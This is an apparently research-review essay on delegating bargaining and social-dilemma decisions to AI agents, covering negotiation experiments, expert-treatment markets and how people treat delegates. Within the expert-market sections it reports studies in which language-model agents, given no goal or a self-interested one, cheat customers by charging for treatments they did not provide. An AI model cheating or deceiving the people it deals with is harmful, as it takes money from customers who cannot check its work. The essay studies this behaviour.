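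Her instruction differs from what she wants, because taken literally it means aiming for $21,999. She may have worded it that way because people say such things to each other and expect the listener to know the limits. She also didn't tell the agent about the dealer's offer, which makes selling for $17,500 worse than not selling, or say whether it may invent a rival bidder. The model fills these gaps with its default behaviour, meaning whatever its training has made likely. It also has to interpret what the other side says. If the buyer's agent claims to have found the same car for $19,000, the model's next offer depends on whether it treats the claim as true or as a bluff.

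Suppose the car sells for $19,000. From the price alone, the seller can't tell whether her agent fell for a bluff or gave in too easily, and a researcher can't tell whether the seller wanted to be generous.

Giving the agent a social weight α wouldn't solve this. Changing the price only moves money from one person to the other, so an agent with α below 1 still asks for as much as it can get, as in the dictator game. If she wants a price of $20,000, she has to state that price as a norm.

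### First results from four games

Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis included language models and three simpler kinds of agent in the four-game study that RC Trust described in July 2026. They registered the study in advance and planned for 3,200 participants.

Delegation raised giving in the dictator game but lowered cooperation in the other three games. The researchers' own institution reported only the direction of these first results, not the rates, so the effects may be large or small. It gave no separate results for people who wrote prompts.

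No single change in people's motives easily explains this pattern. If delegating made people care more about others, they would give more in the dictator game, but they should also cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma. If it made them more pessimistic about the other player, they would have a reason to hunt the hare, and people who cooperate only with cooperators would defect in the prisoner's dilemma. But pessimism should also have raised cooperation in the snowdrift game, where someone who expects the other driver to stay in the car should get out and shovel. Greed would explain why fewer people shovel, but it would also reduce giving, and it gives people no reason to prefer a hare to a shared stag.

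Perhaps people see giving money away as a question of values and the other three games as contests, and delegating strengthens whichever view they take of a game. RC Trust reports that participants in all four games treated delegation as a way to earn more, and were more likely to delegate again if it had earned them more than playing themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, an agent that defects always earns its owner more than one that cooperates, so people who learn from their earnings could come to rely on selfish agents.

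The result for the prisoner's dilemma is the opposite of what de Melo's team found when people programmed cars. De Melo's participants played ten rounds in groups of four, which may have given them more reason to set an example. Participants in the new study apparently both delegated and played directly, since they could compare their earnings from each. If so, the full data may show whether the same person chooses differently through an agent, which de Melo's experiments left open.

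### Writing a playbook for a car sale

In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra studied the sale of a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it, using the same figures as the sale above. Participants saw examples of good and bad prompts, then each wrote two "strategic playbooks", one for an agent that would buy the car and one for an agent that would sell it. They could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting the playbooks. The agents then bargained with other participants' agents over several rounds. If they failed to agree, the seller got the $18,000 trade-in price and the buyer paid the $22,000 dealer price, so neither gained anything.

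A participant's bonus was the average of what their two agents gained, divided by 1,000. Someone whose agents always split the $4,000 evenly would earn $2. Every extra dollar one agent gained was a dollar less for another, so the average bonus across participants could not exceed $2, and each failed negotiation lowered it.

In a separate condition, people negotiated the same sale with each other in real time, also for a bonus that depended on their gains. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a second-hand account from a company that sells simulated shoppers, reports that 299 participants wrote prompts and 304 negotiated directly. It also reports that about 35% of the deals between people were even splits, compared with about 14% of those between agents. If each of the 304 people negotiated once, the 35% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due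 to chance.

eLLMo concludes that delegation erodes the norm of fairness. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, read the same paper as showing that agents reproduce social norms, because fair splits were common. Both descriptions can be accurate. Imas and colleagues found a cluster of outcomes at the even split, which wouldn't appear if agents settled on prices at random, but the cluster was smaller than among people.

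The smaller cluster doesn't show that people want unfair agents, because the researchers told participants to gain as much as possible. They gave everyone this goal so that differences in outcomes couldn't come from differences in what people wanted. People who negotiated in person had the same incentive and still chose even splits more often. They may have felt uncomfortable asking a live partner for more, or may have stopped at $20,000 because it is an obvious place to stop. An experiment could separate these explanations by having people negotiate in person while a screen displays a different suggested round number.

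Outcomes also varied slightly more between agents than between people. eLLMo reports 16.5% higher variance, which makes the typical distance from the average only about 8% larger. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) describes the spread in its abstract as "if anything" greater. The firmer finding is that the spread didn't shrink, even though the agents ran on the same model with the same facts and the same goal.

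### How much of the writer ends up in the deal

A model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, so some of the variation in results would remain even if every participant had submitted the same text. To separate this randomness from the effect of the writers, Imas and colleagues looked at how each agent did against many opponents. According to eLLMo, about 73% of the variation in how the $4,000 was divided was associated with who had written the two prompts. Imas and colleagues report that numerical summaries of the prompts' wording explained 63% of the variation, and that participants' measured characteristics, including demographics, personality and attitudes to risk, explained about 16.9%.

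The agents never saw this personal information, so it could affect the result only through what people wrote. In eLLMo's account, women did worse than men when they sold the car in person, but women's selling agents did better than men's.

Each participant wrote only one prompt per role, so the 73% may reflect the wording they happened to choose as well as their lasting traits. If the same people wrote new prompts a month later, the link between person and outcome might be much weaker. The 16.9% is a better guide to how much the measured traits matter, and it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

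Imas and colleagues attribute part of the spread to "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own goal. eLLMo attributes to this skill all the variation that the measured traits don't explain, about 83%. But 27% of the variation in eLLMo was unrelated to who wrote the instructions, so if both percentages describe the same variation, skill could explain at most 56%. That 56% would also have to include the effects of unmeasured traits and lucky wording.

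Everyone in this experiment had the same goal, so a poor result was a sign of a poor prompt. Outside the laboratory, people's goals differ too. An agent may bargain ruthlessly because its principal is ruthless, or because the principal wrote "get the best price" without thinking further. The other side couldn't tell which from the agent's behaviour.

### When writers misjudge what works

People may also write a selfish prompt because they mistakenly expect it to earn more. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran an international competition in which participants wrote and refined prompts for AI agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. According to MIT Sloan, many participants assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, but cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse.

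Made-up numbers for the car sale show how this can happen. A firm agent insists on $3,000 of the $4,000 gain. A soft agent splits the gain evenly with another soft agent but accepts the remaining $1,000 against a firm one. Each cell lists the seller's gain, then the buyer's.

| | Soft buyer | Firm buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Soft seller | 2,000, 2,000 | 1,000, 3,000 |
| Firm seller | 3,000, 1,000 | 0, 0 |

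This is the snowdrift game. Firmness pays against a soft agent and fails against another firm one. If a share q of the opponents is firm, a firm agent gains 3,000(1 − q) on average and a soft one gains 2,000 − 1,000q. The firm agent therefore does better only while fewer than half of its opponents are firm. In a competition where many people expect ruthlessness to win, it could lose for that reason alone. (Warmth in the competition was partly a matter of tone, though, and an agent can be friendly and firm at once.)

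Counting selfish prompts would overstate how selfish people are if some writers misjudged the game. Showing writers how their agents fared and letting them revise their prompts would help distinguish selfishness from misjudgment. Writers who wanted only to earn more would probably soften their prompts if they saw that firmness lost money.

### The prompt and the model

In *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic had its language model, Claude, interview employees about what they wanted to trade, their asking prices and their preferred negotiating style. Each employee's answers became a custom prompt for their agent. The agents then bought and sold the employees' real belongings in four parallel marketplaces. Two ran entirely on Claude Opus, and the other two mixed Opus with Claude Haiku, a less capable model.

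Instructions about negotiating style barely mattered, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got higher prices, but only because they had set higher opening prices. The model mattered more, and agents running on Opus got better terms than those running on Haiku. People with Haiku agents didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus agents. Of the 28 participants who had used both models in different runs, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

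The two studies varied different things, which may be why this result looks like the opposite of what Imas and colleagues found. Imas and colleagues gave everyone the same model, so differences in outcomes came mainly from the prompts. If half of their participants had used a much weaker model, the prompts would probably have explained less of the variation. They also tried better models and found little difference. Anthropic's participants didn't write the final prompts. An interviewer that puts everyone's wishes into a similar format may remove some of the differences between skilled and unskilled writers, but it may also lose some of what people meant.

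The opening prices suggest that agents carry out specific parts of an instruction, such as "start at $30", more reliably than vague ones, such as "negotiate hard". The model has to decide how hard to negotiate, and two versions of that instruction may produce much the same behavior. A principal who cares about fairness might therefore get better results by writing "accept an even split" than "be fair".

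### What models do when the instruction leaves other people out

None of the studies so far shows what a model would do without guidance about others. Researchers usually test this by writing the prompts themselves and having models play each other, so the results show how models behave, not what people want from them.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six recent models, including models from Google's Gemini 3 family, in four games. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. In their three-player public goods game, cooperating costs a player 1/2 and gives each of the other two 1/2. An agent with a social weight of at least 1/2 would cooperate in either game. When the games were played once, every model defected throughout, regardless of its size or whether it reasoned at length before answering. But Tewolde and colleagues say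 their instructions gave the models selfish goals, so the models were following instructions when they defected.

Erlei and Meub tested how GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, behaves with no stated goal. They used it in a market where customers can't judge what they need, as with car repairs or medical treatment. An expert sees whether a customer has a big problem or a small one. The big treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while the small treatment costs 2 and solves only a small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer.

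Suppose a customer with a big problem agrees to pay 7. If the expert gives the big treatment, the expert gains 1 and the customer gains 3. If the expert gives the small one and still charges 7, the expert gains 5 and the customer loses 7. Compared with honest treatment, cheating earns the expert 4 more and leaves the customer 10 worse off, so an expert with a social weight of at least 0.4 would be honest.

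In Erlei and Meub's market, GPT-5.1 experts given no goal tried to cheat when they could, much like experts told to be self-interested. Telling the experts to dislike inequality or to care about the total payoff almost eliminated dishonesty.

Adding a sentence about others can also harm the principal. In one-round markets, experts that cared about the total attracted customers with ruinously low prices. An agent with α = 1 might do this because the price only moves money between expert and customer, so the agent has no reason to keep it high. Treating a customer properly adds 6 to the total on average, compared with 1.6 if the customer stays away, so the agent will accept even a price below cost to bring the customer in, and the principal bears the loss. Experts that disliked inequality didn't ruin themselves, but in longer markets they gave the big treatment to more customers with small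 problems.

Defaults have also changed over time. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024) describes a study by Brookins and colleagues in which a language model gave more in the dictator game than people do and never kept everything. Fontana and colleagues, cited by Tewolde and colleagues, found earlier models unusually forgiving in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips that each player privately valued differently. Two models from May 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, made cautious offers that gave a lot away, and other copies of the same model usually accepted them. People's offers looked fairer but were rejected more often. GPT-4o still did about as well as people, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. In the medium-difficulty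 version, GPT-4o achieved 62% of the possible gains and people achieved 59%.

These studies used different games and prompts, so they don't measure a trend. They do suggest that the instruction "get me the best price you can" might have produced an agent that gave in too easily in 2024 and one that cheated in 2026. If a user leaves fairness to the model's default, an update could change how the agent behaves even if the instructions stay the same.

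### Reading the other side

An agent may have the right goal and still misjudge whom it is dealing with. In Erlei and Meub's market, GPT-5.1 also played the customers, and it chose experts mainly for their low prices. This made it easy to exploit, even when experts had to charge for the treatment they gave.

1. One expert charges 3 for the small treatment and 5 for the big one. The big treatment costs 6 to provide, so a selfish expert gives everyone the small one. Half of all problems are big, so a customer gains 5 − 3 = 2 on average.
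2. Another expert charges 3 and 7. It earns 1 on either treatment and has no reason to cheat. A customer's problem is always solved at an average price of 5, so the customer gains 5.

An agent that compares only prices picks the first expert and costs its principal 3. The instruction "Find me the cheapest honest expert" wouldn't fix this unless the agent also compared prices with costs.

How a model negotiates can depend on which company made it. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts in 9,840 negotiations. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself under the same prompts, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. So a Qwen user might get a good deal as a buyer and a bad one as a seller. When the top Qwen model sold to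 other companies' best models, it got only 27% of the gains. Weaker models sometimes misread the contract. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the best models never did.

Liang and Xu found that the strongest influence on how the gains were divided was how patient the prompt told each agent to be. A principal can choose any level of patience for the prompt, regardless of how much delay actually hurts them. But if both principals exaggerate their patience, both may lose, because delay shrinks the gains they are bargaining over. The agents in the study already lost between 21% and 34% of the possible gains to delay.

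An agent can also reveal information about its user to the other side. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a buyer agent a description of the consumer it was shopping for. From the conversation alone, a seller could infer almost exactly how much that consumer would pay, because the agent behaved consistently with the description. Alavi and Nozari argue that no change to the prompt can prevent this. A description that helps an agent choose what its user would like can therefore also raise the price.

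In the prisoner's dilemma, an arrangement between agents can remove the need to guess what the other will do. Tewolde and colleagues gave their models access to a mediator, a third party that can make a player's move according to a published plan. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both use it, and defects for a player who uses it alone. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3. If the other player uses the mediator, a player gets 2 by using it too and 1 by defecting. If the other player doesn't use it, using it gives the same payoff as defecting. So even an agent with α = 0 has a reason to use the mediator and no reason to avoid it.

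Mediators and contracts produced the most cooperation among the models that had defected every time without them. In a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what each does. Repeating the game worked much less well when the models kept meeting new partners.

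## When people choose to hand a decision to an agent

In most experiments with programmed agents, the researchers decided who would use one. Elsewhere, people choose for themselves whether to delegate, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

Suppose half of a population cooperates 20% of the time and the other half 80%, and using an agent changes neither figure. An experiment that made everyone delegate would find that agents cooperate 50% of the time. But if people can choose, and only the less cooperative half delegates, agents will cooperate 20% of the time. Anyone who compares those agents with the people still playing directly, who cooperate 80% of the time, may wrongly conclude that delegation makes people selfish.

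To separate these two things, researchers need some people who play directly, some who must delegate and some who may choose. Köbis and colleagues had all three groups in their die-roll studies, and people who chose to delegate were about as honest as those who had to. This suggests that those who chose to delegate were not much more or less honest to begin with, but only the researchers lost money when participants cheated. RC Trust's study of four games has the same three groups and puts other participants' money at stake, so its full data should show whether people who choose to delegate are more or less cooperative than people who have no choice.

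### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game in groups of three and decided on every turn whether to use an AI. The player whose turn it was proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined.

Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help available in each. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. All three ran on the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players couldn't see whether the others were using the help.

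| Help available | Used for offers | Used for replies to offers | Change in the group's gains | Players who would choose it next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 54.9% | 28.5% | +0.6 points | 44% |
| Coach | 43.4% | 27.3% | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Delegate | 48.5% | 26.4% | +8.4 points | 19% |

Groups with no AI achieved 53.7% of the most they could have gained, and the changes are percentage-point differences from that figure. The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI next time. The most popular kind of help hardly raised gains, and fewer than one player in five wanted the kind that seemed to raise them most.

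The delegate's result is only suggestive because its p-value of 0.033 rises to 0.10 after a correction for testing three kinds of help. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the model took about ten of them, which left people using the adviser or the coach less time to think but did not disadvantage the delegate.

Players who never let the delegate make an offer also did well, averaging 21.8% of the group's possible gains each, compared with 17.9% for players in groups without AI. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's offers improved the trades available to everyone. But this difference isn't significant after correction either (p = 0.16), and they caution that good bargainers may have preferred to play for themselves. Such selection is probably part of the explanation, because adviser games produced about as many good AI-assisted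 trades, yet players who never used the adviser for an offer gained nothing from them.

It is also unclear whether delegating benefited the players who did it. Players who used the delegate for at least one offer averaged 20.1%, slightly less than those who didn't. Having a delegate available raised the average across all players by 2.8 points. Zhu and colleagues divide this increase by the share of players who used the delegate, 64.6%, and get a gain of 4.3 points from delegating. This calculation attributes the whole increase to the players who delegated, although the average rose more among those who didn't. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that a group does better when delegates are available, but much less evidence that a player who turned one down was making a mistake.

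Zhu and colleagues call this a social dilemma of adoption. In a strict social dilemma, each player would gain by leaving the delegating to others. But Zhu and colleagues say that delegating also benefits the user, and that people hold back because they want to stay in control. If so, the obstacle is a preference for making decisions oneself rather than a conflict between one player's money and the group's.

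People who trusted AI more before the game used it more, with a correlation of about 0.25. Those who wanted no AI next time had been the least confident beforehand, but they reported less mental effort than the others (2.71 on a five-point scale, against 3.31 to 3.50). The survey before the game covered trust, experience and confidence but not generosity, so we can't tell from this study whether cooperative people delegate more.

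### Handing over to a machine or to a person

People often delegate too little to other people, especially when they badly want control over a decision. In three studies reported in *Rise of the machines*, Candrian and Scherer (2022) found that people were more willing to hand a decision to an AI than to a human, and that this preference was stronger when the decision could bring losses. Explaining how the agent reached its decisions made people more willing to delegate to a human but not to an AI.

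Candrian and Scherer draw on earlier research into social risk, the risk that comes from depending on another person. A human agent may be careless with someone else's money or have their own plans for it, and this probably worries people more when they stand to lose. Explaining how a human agent works could ease that worry. People may not have the same worry about a machine, in which case an explanation would help less.

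These studies compare one agent with another, so they don't show that people like delegating. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) found that participants delegated too little to both human and AI agents, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did. They too were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suspect that apparent distrust of algorithms is often a wish to make one's own decisions. That would fit the collective-risk experiments, where most people who had used an agent said they would rather play the game themselves.

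People also prefer delegating to machines over people when the outcome depends on someone else's behaviour. In *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making*, participants played a version of the trust game, in which one player lends money and the other decides whether to repay. Lenders were more willing to delegate the lending decision to an algorithm than to another person. Hüholt and Szech's two experiments with 5,639 participants went against earlier research suggesting that people want humans to make moral decisions.

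In social dilemmas, therefore, studies of human intermediaries probably understate how often people will delegate to software, and they provide little evidence about which people will delegate.

### Experts who could choose their agent's objective

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, studied this choice in a market with more room for cheating. The market had the same payoffs as the expert-treatment market that Erlei and Meub later simulated, but its experts and customers were people. Experts could handle their own customers or let Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the prices and choose the treatments.

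In one version, the model's objective was to maximise the expert's payoff. In the other, experts who delegated chose the model's objective. Customers always saw the prices and which experts had delegated, and some also saw the objectives.

A large majority of experts delegated, and more did so when they could choose the objective. A small majority of those chose one that took the customer into account. Some wanted the model to maximise the total payoff, and about 20% wanted it to factor in fairness between expert and customer. Nobody had told the experts that customers might see the objective, so they can't have chosen it to attract business.

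Customers would want to know because prices alone can mislead them. With no rules against cheating, the self-interested model charged 3 for the small treatment and 5 for the big one, while the model that maximised the total charged 4 and 8. Half of all problems are big and a solved problem is worth 10, so an honest expert would leave the customer 6 on average at the first pair of prices and 4 at the second. Someone who sees only prices should therefore prefer the first. But the self-interested model gives everyone the small treatment and charges them 5, the price of the big one. This solves only half the problems, so its customers gain 5 − 5 = 0 on average, less than the 1.6 they would get by not going to an expert.

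When experts chose the objective but customers couldn't see it, 53% of the customers who picked an expert picked a self-interested model, and 20% picked one that maximised the total. When customers could see the objective, the shares were 11% and 58%. The next table gives the results for the market without rules.

| Model's objective | Customers who approached an expert | Share of possible income achieved | Average per customer | Average per expert |
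|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert, shown | 80% | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert, hidden | 66% | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always self-interested, shown | 56% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always self-interested, hidden | 70% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

A market without agents achieved 61%, and agents improved on that only when experts could choose the objective and customers could see it. Experts did best when every model had a self-interested objective and customers didn't know, so some would have a reason to hide the objective if disclosure were voluntary. When a liability rule forced experts to solve every problem, the four versions no longer differed significantly, because customers had less need to trust anyone.

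The experiment shows that a published objective can work as a signal, but not that people delegate in order to send one, because the experts didn't know they were sending one. If they had known, selfish experts might also have chosen the customer-friendly objective, since it attracted more customers. The objective would then reveal less about the expert's character, but customers could still rely on it, because the model would follow it whatever the expert was like. This depends on the published objective being the real one. The researcher guaranteed that in the experiment, but in an ordinary market, as Erlei notes, it may take regulation to make such a statement credible.

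Erlei found no sign that dishonest experts were more likely to delegate. If they had been, the experts who kept the decision should have cheated less than experts in the market without agents, but they cheated about as often. Delegation could still harm customers. About 30% of experts in the market without agents meant to cheat at least one customer, while the self-interested model cheated whenever it could, even when the expert who delegated to it was honest.

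### Five reasons, and what each predicts

The studies suggest five reasons for delegating, and they lead to different predictions about the people who do it.

| Reason | Cooperation expected from those who delegate |
|---|---|
| Gain | Less in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, more where cooperation attracts partners |
| Effort | Whatever the agent does by default |
| Control | No clear direction, because people who want control tend not to delegate |
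| Concealment | Less than the same people would show in direct play |
| Signalling | More, if others can see and check the agent's objective |

RC Trust's participants were more likely to delegate again if they had gained from delegating. People who choose this way would favour whichever agent earns them the most in a given game. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that is an agent that defects, but in Erlei's market it would be an honest one once customers could see the agents' objectives.

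Someone who delegates to save effort is unlikely to write careful instructions. In the chip game, players who wanted some kind of AI next time had found the game more demanding than those who wanted none. If tired or busy people delegate most often, the model's default behavior matters more than their generosity, and a cooperative person may end up with an agent that cheats.

Control matters mainly because it affects who chooses not to delegate. If selfish people keep the decision to be sure of their money, as Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal's results suggest, the people who delegate will be more generous. But selfish people have less reason to worry about software that follows their instructions, so this pattern may not hold for programmable agents.

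Tontrup and Sprigman's experiment with ChatGPT suggests that concealment can attract generous people and still reduce what they give. Suppose a generous person would give $4 directly but $2 through ChatGPT, while a selfish person chooses not to delegate and gives $1. The delegators then give twice as much as everyone else, and comparing the two groups won't show that delegation halved the delegators' gifts. In other games, people delegated to ChatGPT more readily when the other player wouldn't find out, according to PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026).

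Signalling can also discourage delegation. When customers in Erlei's study learned that every model was self-interested, the share choosing an expert who had not delegated rose from 20% to 53%. Experts in that market who wanted to look trustworthy should therefore have made the decision themselves.

One person may have several of these reasons at once, and most of the experiments vary more than one at a time. A clearer test would have people play a social dilemma directly, then offer them an agent some weeks later and vary only whether the other player sees the agent's objective. If people who had cooperated in the first session took the agent mostly when its objective was visible, they would be signalling. If people who had defected took it mostly when the objective was hidden, concealment would be the better explanation.

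## How other people judge and treat someone's agent

A delegate's earnings depend partly on how other people treat it. Suppose the other person in the helping game helps with probability h. A delegate that helps then earns its principal 3h − 1 on average, and one that refuses earns 3h. At h = 60%, the averages are 0.8 and 1.8. If people are less willing to help software and h falls to 40%, the averages drop to 0.2 and 1.2, so the helpful delegate loses three quarters of its earnings and the selfish one loses a third. If h is below 1/3, the helpful delegate loses money on average.

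This doesn't change how large the social weight α must be to make helping the better choice, because both delegates lose the same 0.6. The threshold does change if people know in advance what a delegate will do and respond to it. Suppose their probability of helping a delegate falls by d when they know it will help them anyway. Being known to help then lowers the principal's expected payoff by 1 + 3d and raises the other person's by 3 + d, so α must be at least (1 + 3d)/(3 + d). With d = 0.2, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If people instead reward known helpers by helping them 20 percentage points more often, it falls to 1/7. If the increase is at least 33.3 points, even a selfish principal does at least as well with a delegate known to help.

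So a principal deciding how cooperative a delegate should be needs to know whether people will reward its help or exploit it.

### What people think an agent may do

Niszczota and Antoniou used a method developed by Krupka and Weber, in which participants earn a bonus for matching the most common rating. The four possible ratings ranged from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The bonus discourages careless answers and attempts to look good, but it also hides participants' own opinions.

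In the British study, one group rated splits made by a person and another rated the same splits made by a language model. Both groups rated the equal split most appropriate. But the model got significantly lower ratings than the person for eight of the eleven splits, those that gave the recipient £0 to £7.

The scale runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.67, so a gap of 0.2 is equivalent to 30% of participants lowering their rating of the model by one step. The gap was largest when the recipient got £4 (0.21) or £5 (0.20), and about half as large at £0 and £7. On average, it was larger for splits that favoured the model's principal than for splits that favoured the recipient.

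The drop at £5 matters most for a principal who wants to be fair. People consider an even split the most appropriate, yet they rate it slightly lower when an agent makes it than when a person does. Some of the disapproval therefore seems to be about delegating the decision at all. People might object to a human go-between too, but no group rated a split made by one. Participants also earned the bonus by matching others in their own group, so a belief that other people dislike AI would be enough to lower the ratings.

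In the second study, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it is to reject each possible offer in the ultimatum game. They judged a model that rejected an offer for its principal no worse than a person who rejected it, with no significant difference for any of the eleven offers. This is good news for people like de Melo's participants, who programmed their agents to turn down unfair offers more often than they would have in person.

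Niszczota and Antoniou expected people to find it more acceptable to reject a low offer when a model had made it. They found no such difference, but participants did think it more acceptable to reject offers of 6 or more out of 10 when a model had made them. The researchers interpret this as a view that a model shouldn't be too generous with its principal's money. But rejecting an offer of 8 doesn't protect the principal, who then gets nothing instead of 2. Perhaps participants thought the model had made a mistake and that it would be wrong to profit from it.

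Judgements like these don't reliably predict what people do. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues, who found that people rejected low offers more often when they came from an AI than from a person, and high offers less often. Both results differ from the pattern in the judgements, although participants in that experiment played repeatedly.

### Playing against ChatGPT when it acts for someone

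*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 3,552 people, 2,905 of whom played five games for money. An early version of ChatGPT could decide for one player, who still received the earnings. In the versions where players knew that ChatGPT might decide, about 1,900 people made two choices in each situation, one in case the other person decided and one in case ChatGPT decided for that person.

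| Choice | The other person decides | ChatGPT decides for them |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Trust the other player with money | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned after being trusted, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Pick the most popular of five planets in a matching game | 69% | 60% |
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
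| Lowest offer accepted, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, though the last is tiny. They probably have more than one cause. In the stag hunt, nobody gains by abandoning a partner who cooperates, so people who cooperated less with ChatGPT must have doubted that it would cooperate. People who returned less money kept more for themselves at the expense of a real person. Doubt can't explain that, because the other side had already trusted them. In the matching game, both players earned more if they named the same planet, so neither generosity nor greed mattered. People were unsure what ChatGPT would pick, and they were right to be, because it rarely picked the popular answer.

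ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. A delegate that did the same in the helping game would earn 0.68 (3 × 0.56 − 1) if others cooperated with it as often as with a person. At the lower rate at which others cooperated with ChatGPT, it would earn 0.47, about 30% less.

The experiment used different payoffs. Each player got 5 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 8 and the cooperator got 1. The averages below follow from the cooperation rates.

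| Who plays | The principal earns | The other player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, each cooperating 56% of the time | 4.37 | 4.37 |
| ChatGPT for the principal, if others treated it like a person | 3.24 | 6.32 |
| ChatGPT for the principal, as others actually treated it | 2.96 | 6.53 |

The principal loses 1.41 by using ChatGPT. Of this, 0.28 comes from people cooperating less with software and 1.13 from ChatGPT cooperating every time. Together, the two players earn more than two people would, but the other player gains more than the combined increase. Dvorak and colleagues report the same pattern in their simulations. Their headline finding that interacting with AI decreases payoffs refers to an index of people's choices, not to total earnings. Total earnings rose in most of the games because ChatGPT was so cooperative.

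People didn't seem to punish players for delegating. Participants were about equally considerate whether ChatGPT took over a player's decision at random or the player chose to hand it over (0.55 and 0.53 on an index from the experiment, a difference that could be due to chance). So the disapproval Niszczota and Antoniou measured may not lead people to treat a delegator worse than someone whose decision a machine took over at random.

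Personalising the agent didn't make other players treat it any better either. Some players first answered seven either-or questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT then imitated a person with those preferences. Other players thought the personalised agent matched its principal's wishes somewhat more closely, but on average they still didn't agree that it represented that person adequately.

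### Hiding the agent

When delegation was hidden, participants made a single choice without knowing whether they faced a person or ChatGPT. They behaved much as they did when they knew they faced a person, even though they expected others to delegate often. People who don't disclose their agents can therefore avoid the worse treatment that comes with disclosing them.

Players delegated 41% of decisions when the delegation was hidden and 38% when it was open. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), reports 36% and 32% for the prisoner's dilemma. We would expect a difference in this direction if people wanted to avoid a bad reaction, but it is small. Most people who delegated in secret would probably have delegated openly too.

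People can also hide their use of an agent, at least for a single decision. The remaining 647 participants tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from people's. They did better than guessing only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. They did better than guessing in every game except the matching game when they could also read a reason for each decision, because ChatGPT's reasons were more technical than people's.

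The procedure may exaggerate the effect of disclosure. Participants who knew about the agent answered for a person and for ChatGPT one after the other, which may have suggested that their answers ought to differ. Those who didn't know gave only one answer. Having each participant face only a person or only a disclosed agent would avoid this problem.

### Who gets the machine's money

People may treat an agent badly because they forget, or never learn, that a person stands to lose. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) tested this with 1,198 Americans, 899 of whom each made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner. They chose either as the dictator or after the partner had moved first. The partner was a person or a machine, and the researchers varied what they told participants about the machine's earnings.

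| Partner | Who received the partner's earnings | How often participants shared |
|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | Another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants weren't told | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine kept them | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

Participants shared far more when a human received the machine's earnings than when nobody did. They still shared significantly less than they did with a person who played directly, although the money reached a human in both cases. This difference can't be a reaction to delegation, because the participant who received the money hadn't chosen the machine or told it what to do. The researchers suggest that a machine makes the person behind it seem more distant.

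The study also estimated how much people cared about a partner who had less than they did. Participants would give up about £0.53 to raise a person's payoff by £1, but only about £0.31 if that person was behind a machine. When no human benefited, the figure was close to zero. These amounts are social weights, so we can compare them with the helping game's threshold of 1/3. An average participant who expected help with certainty would help a person (0.53) but fall just short of helping a person's machine (0.31). The second figure is too close to the threshold for a firm prediction, but it shows how a modest loss of concern could lead a cooperator to exploit a helpful delegate.

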